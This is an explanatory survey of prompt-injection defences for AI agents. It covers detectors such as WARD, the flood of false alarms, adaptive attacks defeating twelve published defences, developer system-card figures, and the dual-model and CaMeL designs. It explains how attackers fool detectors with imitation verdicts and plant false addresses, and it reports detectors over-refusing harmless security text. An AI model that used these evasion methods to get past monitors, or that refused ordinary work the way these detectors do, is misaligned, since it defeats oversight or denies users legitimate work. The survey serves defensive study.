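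The BrowseSafe detector is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It caught 84.1% of the injected test pages and took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught about 80% when it reasoned first, but took 23 to 36 seconds. The researchers set BrowseSafe's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, although their published accuracy figures imply about 1.7% on the test pages. They scored verdicts on single pages and did not measure how many ordinary tasks the false alarms would interrupt.

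BrowseSafe splits a long page into chunks, checks them in parallel and flags the whole page if any chunk looks malicious. This is fast, but it can miss an attack whose parts are in different chunks, and false alarms accumulate. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a page of n chunks would have a chance of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 9.6% for ten chunks. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using whole pages.

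Many of the detectors tested were better at finding injections in hidden elements than in visible text that a language model had rewritten to fit the page. Average accuracy was also higher for explicit commands (84.9%) than for camouflaged wording (74.6%). This is a weakness because cleaning already removes many hidden injections, so a detector is most useful for the visible ones.

*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained entirely on synthetic web pages. GPT-5 wrote pages on 164 topics in 230 design styles, and the researchers inserted instructions from a public collection at random positions. They used 5,375 examples to train the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts text and images. The detector receives the user's request, a screenshot and the page's visible text. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.

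In the team's own test, the larger version caught 98.4% of injected pages and raised no false alarms on 500 clean ones. When the team inserted pop-up attacks into popular websites, it caught 90.2%, and about 9% of its alarms were false. In some failures, the model identified the injection early in its reasoning but no longer took it into account in its verdict. The detector took 3.24 seconds per page, while agents took 5.43 to 7.74 seconds to choose an action, so running it alongside them added no delay. Agents completed a slightly smaller share of ordinary shopping and map tasks with the detector running. Letting the user approve a wrongly flagged page once recovered part of that loss.

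A month later, *WARD* (Cao et al., 2026) reported a much larger loss for the same detector. Most of the WebAgentGuard team also worked on WARD, so this was partly a test of their own earlier work. The larger version of WebAgentGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% of 7,605 harmless browsing steps, or about 1,000 false alarms in 802 tasks, and the share of completed tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points. It also took 10 seconds per step, longer than two of the three agents in the comparison.

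WARD has far more training data, with 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 imitation platforms for email, messaging, shopping and similar uses. An agent browsed the real sites and saved each page's code and a screenshot. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote malicious and harmless insertions for the same kinds of places, such as banners, pop-ups and notifications, so the detector couldn't learn to treat every pop-up as an attack. The imitation platforms supplied attacks as posts, messages and product descriptions.

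The two WARD models are small, at 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The smaller one caught 99.6% of injected pages from unfamiliar sites and wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the clean ones. In the harmless browsing test, it flagged only 0.26% of steps, or about 20, and task completion fell by 0.4 percentage points. It took 2.24 seconds per step, which was less time than any of the agents took.

The table shows the percentage of injected pages that each detector caught when the WARD team tested all three.

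| Test set | BrowseSafe | WebAgentGuard (8 billion) | WARD (0.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD's own unfamiliar sites | 19.4 | 85.2 | 99.6 |
| Popup (deceptive pop-ups) | 0.0 | 76.1 | 100.0 |
| EIA (page elements that try to obtain private data) | 94.8 | 84.7 | 100.0 |
| VPI (attacks in pop-ups, emails and messages) | 0.0 | 78.1 | 100.0 |
| WASP (attacks in users' posts) | 66.7 | 58.3 | 100.0 |

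The comparison is unfair to BrowseSafe, which receives only page code and so can't detect an attack that appears only in the screenshot. WARD also has an advantage in the first row, because its training data and that row's test pages came from the same process. Other groups designed the Popup, EIA and WASP attacks, so WARD's perfect scores on those three are better evidence that it works on unfamiliar attacks. Several of WARD's researchers helped create the VPI test set, so that result is less independent.

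### Attacks on the detector itself

A detector built on a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection for the same reason the agent is, because it receives the page in the same input as its own instructions. An attacker can therefore write one passage for the agent and another for the detector. The detector usually has no tools, so the second passage can't make it send an email or buy anything, but changing the detector's verdict is enough to let the first passage through.

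The WebAgentGuard team tested a plain command telling the detector to declare the page safe. In most cases the detector caught more pages than before, apparently because the command was itself a sign of an attack. Cao and colleagues used a less obvious method, adding text that imitated a finished verdict in the detector's own output format. With this text in the page's code, the larger WebAgentGuard model caught 22.9% of the injected pages from unfamiliar sites, down from 85.2%. An early version of the larger WARD model had the same weakness, catching only 17.3% of the VPI pages when the false verdict was in both the code and the screenshot.

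To correct this, the researchers added text aimed at the detector to 10,500 injected examples, in the code, the screenshot or both. The correct answer for each was still "malicious", and each came with a written explanation. They mixed in 10,500 clean examples so that the model wouldn't flag everything. This teaches WARD to treat text that tries to influence its verdict as evidence of an attack. After the training, both versions caught every page in all five test sets, wherever the false verdict appeared, even though the training data had not included those particular texts.

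The training may make WARD less accurate on pages about security. The clean examples came from the general training set, so probably few of them quoted an attack on a detector for a harmless reason. WARD would then have had little chance to learn the difference between quoting such an attack and making one.

The last stage of training uses adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defence. Gemini 3 Flash writes an injection and revises it based on WARD's response, with up to five attempts per page. It also uses a record of what worked on the same site. A validator discards candidates that are implausible or no longer malicious, and those that fool WARD become training examples. During this stage, WARD receives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and the right location of the injection, 0.5 for the right verdict alone, and 0 otherwise. The cycle runs three times.

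Cao and colleagues then gave the attacker ten attempts per page on unfamiliar sites. It got past the smaller WARD on 5.6% of pages, compared with 28.8% before the last stage, but the attacking model and method were the same as in training. A second test used GPT-5.1 as the attacker and PIArena, an existing attack framework, on text tasks such as summarising reports. Those attacks succeeded against the smaller WARD in 3.2% of cases on average, and in about 92% against two older defences, PromptArmor and PromptGuard. This is stronger evidence because WARD hadn't been trained against that attacker, although the tasks didn't involve web pages. An independent benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, was less encouraging. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across a group of defences that included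 WARD.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system reads 1,000,000 pages, 100 of which contain an injection, and its detector catches 95% of the injected pages and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Injected pages | Clean pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of pages with an injection, r the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

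share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is this small, a higher detection rate hardly changes the result. Catching all 100 injected pages would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean page in 10,500, and none of the three detectors comes close. Even at WARD's 0.26% false-alarm rate in harmless browsing, there would be about 2,600 false alarms, and fewer than 4% of all alarms would be real.

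The example may even be generous, since Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on only about one page in 124,000, although their search missed many. Data from a real browser agent also point to a high share of false alarms. Over about a year, Chen, Zhang and colleagues gathered 1.09 million different pages that the agent's classifier had flagged or that contained suspicious phrases. Three language models then voted on whether each page contained an injection, and they judged that only 5.3% did. That figure includes pages found by the phrase search, which was cruder than the classifier, so it doesn't measure the classifier alone.

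Overall accuracy is also misleading when the events to be detected are rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which people tried to attack an email assistant. In the first phase, 0.8% of the entries fully succeeded. A program that predicted failure for every entry would have been about 99% accurate without identifying any of the successful attacks.

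Liu compares detectors by the share of injections they catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%. By this measure, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on one widely used benchmark and 2.1% on another. Its training data included complete inputs from the first benchmark, which probably explains much of the gap. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, including a message confirming a password change. Since most tasks involve several outputs, these false alarms would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

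### Reading when most alarms are false

If the system in the example blocked every flagged page, it would block 9,999 harmless pages to stop 95 attacks. At that 1% error rate, an agent that reads 20 harmless pages for a task would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a small detector of their own that wrongly blocked 6.9% of clean pages. It reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

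False alarms are also more common on pages that contain words typical of attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* found that adding one such word to harmless text raised refusal rates by 40% to 50%, both in models with defensive training and in separate detectors. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety model Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard, another model in the same test, flagged none, so the problem is avoidable.

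Harmless text about security is especially difficult for detectors to classify. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained with StruQ and SecAlign on 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "override". The StruQ model refused about 70% of them, including instructions for ignoring spaces when comparing two versions of a file. SecAlign models refused at most 6.7% of the general texts but 45% to 65% of those that also used security terms. StruQ and SecAlign are defences inside the agent's own model, but a separate detector that relies on the same words would make the same mistake.

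A user might ask an agent to summarise Unit 42's report on web attacks, which quotes injections. A quoted injection can be identical to a real one, and only the surrounding text shows that it is an example. A detector that checks the page in chunks may not process the quotation and that text together. Blocking the page would prevent the agent from summarising it, and cutting the quotations would remove what the user may most want to read about.

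The system could ask the user, who knows why the agent opened the page. This works if it rarely has to ask. With about 1,000 false alarms in 802 tasks, as in the harmless browsing test of WebAgentGuard, people would probably start approving everything without looking.

A second check can reduce the number of questions. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues propose sending borderline pages to a slower model that reasons better. If the system in the example sent all its alarms to a second model, and that model wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones, about 500 false alarms would remain instead of 9,999, which is still five times the number of real attacks. The two models may well make mistakes on the same pages.

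The system could also let the agent read a flagged page but take away its other tools for the rest of the task, including the ability to open new addresses. The agent could still summarise the Unit 42 report. An injection could distort the summary but couldn't make the agent send a message or spend money. A false alarm would inconvenience the user but wouldn't block the page, so the operator could tolerate more false alarms. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues suggest that systems that handle flagged pages efficiently could run at false-alarm rates of 5% or even 10%, and so would catch considerably more attacks.

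## How filters fare against attackers who adapt

Most tests of labels and detectors use attacks written in advance. A real attacker can see that an attack failed, change it and try again. Several defences that stopped nearly every prewritten attack stopped very few once the attacker could adapt.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, researchers collect hundreds or thousands of injections, run the agent on each one and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Many researchers use fixed tests because they take few resources and are easy to repeat.

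Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be called robust only if it survives adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to suit that defence. They take the standard from computer security and cryptography, where designers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power.

An adaptive attacker can always use the attacks in the fixed set, so the best adaptive success rate is at least as high as the fixed one and could be as high as 100%. A high attack success rate on a fixed test therefore shows that a defence is weak, but a low rate doesn't show that it is strong. The attacks in a public set worked against some earlier model, and developers have had time to train on them, as happened with the detector PIGuard.

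In image recognition too, researchers published defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and others regularly broke them with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider language model defences worse tested than image recognition defences were a decade ago, because so many teams reuse old lists of attacks or run generic attack software without adjusting it. Adaptive tests are also limited, because a failed attack shows only that those attackers did not break the defence with the time and computing power they had.

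### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If a defence cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance.

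Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, while the chance of at least one success was 33.6% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. If attempts were independent, the chances for 10 and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%.

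In a later test, the successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, includes a test with 129 browser scenarios and 10 attempts at each. With no safeguards outside the model, about 48 of the attempts (3.70%) succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one. Only 11 did, and in those about 43% of attempts succeeded. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular user's risk. An agent doing one kind of task may be nearly safe, while an agent doing another may be compromised on the second or third attempt.

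The formula can also understate the danger, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and the tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. Once an attack has worked, the attacker can also reuse it against other people who have the same agent.

### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Ten deal with prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, with jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

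The team used four kinds of attacker. Three were automated. One used mathematical information from inside the model, one was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and one used a language model to vary earlier attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed and checked the successes by hand.

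| Defence | Approach | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to show where it came from | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, tuned by computer | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injected examples | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on injected examples | 96% |
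| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Most of these defences had looked almost perfect. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the tasks its own developers had used.

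The detectors faced an attacker who could see their verdicts and confidence scores, which outsiders often can't. But the people in the competition also got past them, with 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting. Many successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a detector could have caught them only by flagging many more harmless pages. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, perhaps partly because it has a high false-alarm rate.

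MELON's design depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. An automated attacker with access to the paper and the code succeeded 95% of the time, and one without information about the second run still succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone in the competition broke it, so a typical participant may not have beaten the software. Still, a developer who runs only automated attacks will miss weaknesses that people can find.

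Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets to test whether each defence could fail, and deliberately did not measure how much effort each failure took. Their results refute claims of robustness but do not show that the defences are useless. The researchers still recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

They also point to a more promising kind of training. In image recognition, the training that produced real robustness searched for new attacks while the model was learning, instead of using a list prepared in advance. SecPO and WARD take a similar approach to prompt injection, but results from an independent benchmark that included WARD suggest that this hasn't solved the problem.

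### Comparing defences on the same attacks

Results from different tests are a poor basis for choosing among these imperfect defences. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compared several defences on the same attacks. The agents worked at the command line, on jobs such as fixing software and organising files. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and the output of commands.

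Without defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded across 19 models, as judged by a language model. The true rate is probably higher, because this judge tended to miss successful attacks that human reviewers noticed. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 followed the injection in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 also finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack.

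Nguyen and colleagues compared defences using five models, 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable. This is why the starting rate in this table is high.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard (guard model) | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard (guard model) | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 41.9% |
| Delimiters naming the source of each text | 25.7% |
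| Instruction hardening | 14.3% |

Instruction hardening means telling the model explicitly not to obey instructions in the material it reads. Hines and colleagues had found that a similar warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models may be better at following such a warning. Its effect on ordinary work varied between models. Under attack, the warning raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed by 42.4 percentage points, presumably because injections no longer diverted it, but lowered the share for Gemma 3 12B by 16.9 points.

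Paraphrasing is meant to break up the wording of an attack, but it can also restate the instruction more clearly. It slightly raised the attack success rate for two of the five models. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard did poorly because they are built to detect unsafe conversations, and an instruction to change a configuration file doesn't resemble one. Their failure is a reason not to use a chat filter to detect injections, but it is little evidence of how well detectors trained on injections work.

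All these attacks were written in advance, and none was adapted to get around the warning, so 14.3% is a lower bound on the attack success rate against instruction hardening. The prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested started with a much lower rate and still collapsed when attackers adapted. Against such attackers, delimiters might work better than hardening, or both might fail completely.

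A fixed attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with security. In another part of the study, the researchers took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple agent software and replayed them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22.4%, worked again. Some of the drop may reflect better software, and some is chance, because the researchers had picked combinations that had already worked once and models vary from run to run. The researchers also replayed the attacks unchanged, whereas an attacker targeting Claude Code would have rewritten them for it.

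### What the developers report

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes both a fixed and an adaptive test. The fixed test uses 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan collected in a contest and that had worked across several models. In the adaptive test, professional attackers targeted the models in a browser through Anthropic's product Claude Cowork. The figures below show the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded against models that reason before acting.

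| Model | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Browser attacks, 10 attempts | Browser attacks with auto mode, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 62.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 8.5% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 against the fixed attacks in the first column, but in the browser, adaptive attackers broke Mythos 5 in more than half of the scenarios and Sonnet 5 in 9 of 129. The columns differ in setting as well as adaptation, since the fixed attacks covered coding, tool use and control of a computer's desktop instead of a browser. A rate for one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported an extreme case from the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a graphical interface,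 the attackers' chance of success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% with safeguards switched on.

The last column shows the most encouraging published result for a browser agent. Auto mode adds a detector that inspects incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. None of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 with reasoning succeeded. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the attackers revised their attacks against auto mode itself or only against the model, which matters especially given the results of Nasr and colleagues.

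Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. However, Anthropic also found Opus 5.5 more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, gives an estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover coding, tool use and computer use, with no separate rate for browsers. The test used 1,810 fixed attacks, again from Gray Swan. In OpenAI's own automated test, the share of single indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. That test uses evaluations from the same project as GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI trains Astra against, so the improvement may be smaller against an unfamiliar attacker.

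Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are hard to compare even when they use the same supplier and the same number of attempts. Anthropic's card reports an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reports 27.0%, most likely because OpenAI used a larger set that included later attacks. An attack success rate means little unless the reader also knows the attack set, the number of attempts and which safeguards were running.

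### When imperfect layers help

Neither company presents these rates as a solution, and OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for the agent in its Atlas browser. Defenders argue that an imperfect filter can still be worth having because it makes an attack take more effort. Anthropic adds that its tests are harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks being caught with every failed attempt.

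Combining imperfect defences can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If a detector misses 10% of an attacker's injections and the model obeys 5% of those it receives, 0.5% of attempts succeed, so the attacker needs 200 attempts on average. Adding a check on outgoing actions that misses 20% of attacks would raise the average to 1,000.

This multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, which is probably untrue of two detectors trained on similar examples. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of guardrails as well as single ones. Auto mode's two parts are more plausibly independent because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. Still, an extra layer sometimes adds very little. In earlier browser tests by Anthropic, with an automated attacker and 100 attempts per environment, the first version of its safeguards reduced the attack success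 rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. An improved version reduced it to 1.4%.

Failed attempts also need to have consequences for the attacker. If the agent is a public product, an attacker can subscribe to it, test attacks on a private page and publish only the version that works. The target then sees one attempt instead of 1,000. The company that runs the model could still notice the tests, because they pass through its detectors, but only if it looks for accounts that repeatedly trigger those detectors. If anyone can download the model, attackers can run the tests on their own copy, where nobody else can see them.

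Web pages create a further difficulty because one page can reach many agents. If 100,000 agents read a page and its injection has a 0.1% chance of working on each, it will succeed 100 times on average, whether or not the successes are independent. A low success rate therefore protects each user fairly well but still leaves the attacker with victims, unless someone finds and blocks the page early.

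Layers of filters work best against attackers who have little to gain from any one target and can't test their attacks without being detected. Much of what is on the web now comes from such attackers. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were mostly stock phrases, and a detector is good enough against a $3 licence-key scam if it makes the scam unprofitable. But someone who wants a particular company's customer records may be willing to pay for 1,000 attempts, and a single success can be enough to harm the company.

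## Having one model read and another act

Filters lower the chance that a model follows instructions in a hostile page, but an attacker can keep trying. Another approach is to assume that any model that reads the page may follow them, and to split the work between two models. The planner decides on actions and has tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools.

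### Willison's two models

Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, seven months after he coined the term "prompt injection". A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models. When a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the planner sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only the name. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The planner sends a command to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user. The planner never receives the text of the email or the summary.

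The planner can safely receive an answer that is too restricted to contain an instruction. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of five categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of the five before passing it on. A free-text summary has to stay hidden from the planner because it could repeat an injection from the email.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection is lost if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner. The user also still sees the quarantined model's output, so an injected summary could, for instance, persuade them to paste private data into an attacker's website.

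In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's email address. The planner has to rely on the quarantined model to extract the address. If someone has planted an injection in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead. The planner never sees the address, so the plan runs as intended but sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example of the same weakness, in which the quarantined model copies a user's notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

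### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI.

Before any untrusted content arrives, CaMeL's planner turns the user's whole request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model with a question and a required type of answer, such as an email address.

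The interpreter also attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. The record lists the value's sources and the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). If the program computes one value from another, the new value keeps the old one's sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. The system can then ask the user whether to go ahead.

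This is close to the parameterised query Willison hoped for in 2022, except that a model writes a new structure for each request, so the user can ask for things no developer foresaw.

The split may also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner then never receives the user's emails or files.

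### Emailing a document to a supplier

Suppose a user gives an agent a link to a supplier's contact page and asks it to find the supplier's email address and send a contract there. The planner might write this program:

```
page     = fetch_page(link_from_user)
address  = ask_quarantined("Find the supplier's email address", page, EmailAddress)
document = open_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
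```

As it runs, the interpreter builds up these records:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `page` | Web page | Anyone |
| `address` | Web page, through the quarantined model | Anyone |
| `document` | The user's files | The user and people they have shared it with |

If an attacker has hidden a line on the page claiming that the supplier has a new email address, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. This passes the type check because it is a valid email address. Without a policy, the contract would go to the attacker.

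The hidden line can't change the plan. It could tell the quarantined model to open the user's other files or forward their inbox, but the program has no step that does either, and the quarantined model can't add one. If the model returned such an instruction instead of an address, the interpreter would reject it as the wrong type.

A policy can catch the false address by allowing an email only if the recipient's address came from the user or their contacts. The record for `address` lists a web page as its source, so the interpreter stops before sending and prompts the user to approve the recipient.

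The policy would stop the genuine address too, because that also comes from the page, so a stopped address doesn't mean the policy has detected an attack. The check is hard to evade because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. It would also stop a false address that came with no instruction at all. But the user has to decide whether the address is right, and they probably asked the agent to find it because they didn't know it. The list of permitted readers can make it unnecessary to ask the user in some cases. If the document were a public brochure, for example, a policy could let it go to any address.

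### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark contains 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a bank, a travel agency and the workplace chat service Slack. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with their own test of the undefended model. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL on three other models, with nobody available to approve blocked actions.

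| Model | Source of CaMeL figures | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Published results | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | *Kairos* | 82.7% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | *Kairos* | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | *Kairos* | 29.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 0.0% |

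The task figures are for runs without attacks. When the researchers added injections, GPT-4o completed about as many tasks with CaMeL (54.5%) as without it (50.0%), presumably because injections often diverted the undefended agent. CaMeL's developers also reported that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. In another full run, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

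Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of CaMeL's fixed plan from that of its policies. They ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. Without policies, it completed 66.7% of them with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 37.5% with either model. The sample is small, but it suggests that policy refusals reduced completion more than planning without seeing the data did.

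Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary of recent transactions. The fixed plan should stop these attacks by itself. In the other 47, the plan already contained an action the attacker could use.

Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 completed runs without policies, and in none of the 588 with them. The policies are probably more worthwhile than this small difference suggests, because the attacks in AgentDojo are fixed. An attacker who knew that the agent used CaMeL would stop trying to change the plan and instead try to change an address or an amount, which the policies protect.

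Two of the five successful attacks show how a planner can undermine its own protection. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to one of the agent's tools, so whoever controlled the file could choose any of those tools without changing the program.

Two attacks also succeeded in the CaMeL developers' own evaluation, and Garby and colleagues report the developers' explanations. In the first, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following a document's instructions, which the developers considered outside the threats that CaMeL addresses. In the second, the benchmark checked for particular text, so it counted the agent's word-for-word quotation of hotel reviews as a successful attack.

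### Successors in 2026

CaMeL handles one request with one agent, and several groups have tried to extend it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) covers agents that remember earlier results. An agent might save an invoice with a false account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user might ask it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner reads the saved invoice to find out what the user means, an injection in it could influence the new plan. In SPA, later planners receive only a description of each saved result. The planner's program retrieves the invoice when it runs, along with the invoice's original security labels. On a version of AgentDojo with linked requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

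The guarantee can also break when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents without policies. A coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database ended up in the summary. The coordinator's planner never read the summary, but its program pasted it into the request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also planned an email to the attacker. A policy on recipients might not have helped, because the messaging agent would have recorded the attacker's address as coming from its user too.

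The remedy, called multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and keeps each value's records when the value passes between agents. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The flaw therefore rarely mattered against the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knew about it could have targeted it.

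CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it starts. CaMeL applies each policy only when the program reaches the relevant action, and by then the program may have sent messages or changed files in ways that are hard to undo. CaMeLoT models every path the program could take and tests each one against rules, such as a ban on disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and can add the missing step. Since no tool has run yet, this feedback contains no untrusted content.

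Websites are harder because each action in a program needs a predictable effect. A tool called `send_email` always sends an email, but a click can open a product page or buy the product, depending on what is under the cursor. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Baya, that gives the planner a list of named operations for each site instead of clicks. Baya writes a program with these operations and tests it on made-up data before running it on the real site. If the program fails there, the planner receives a restricted error report with no content from the site.

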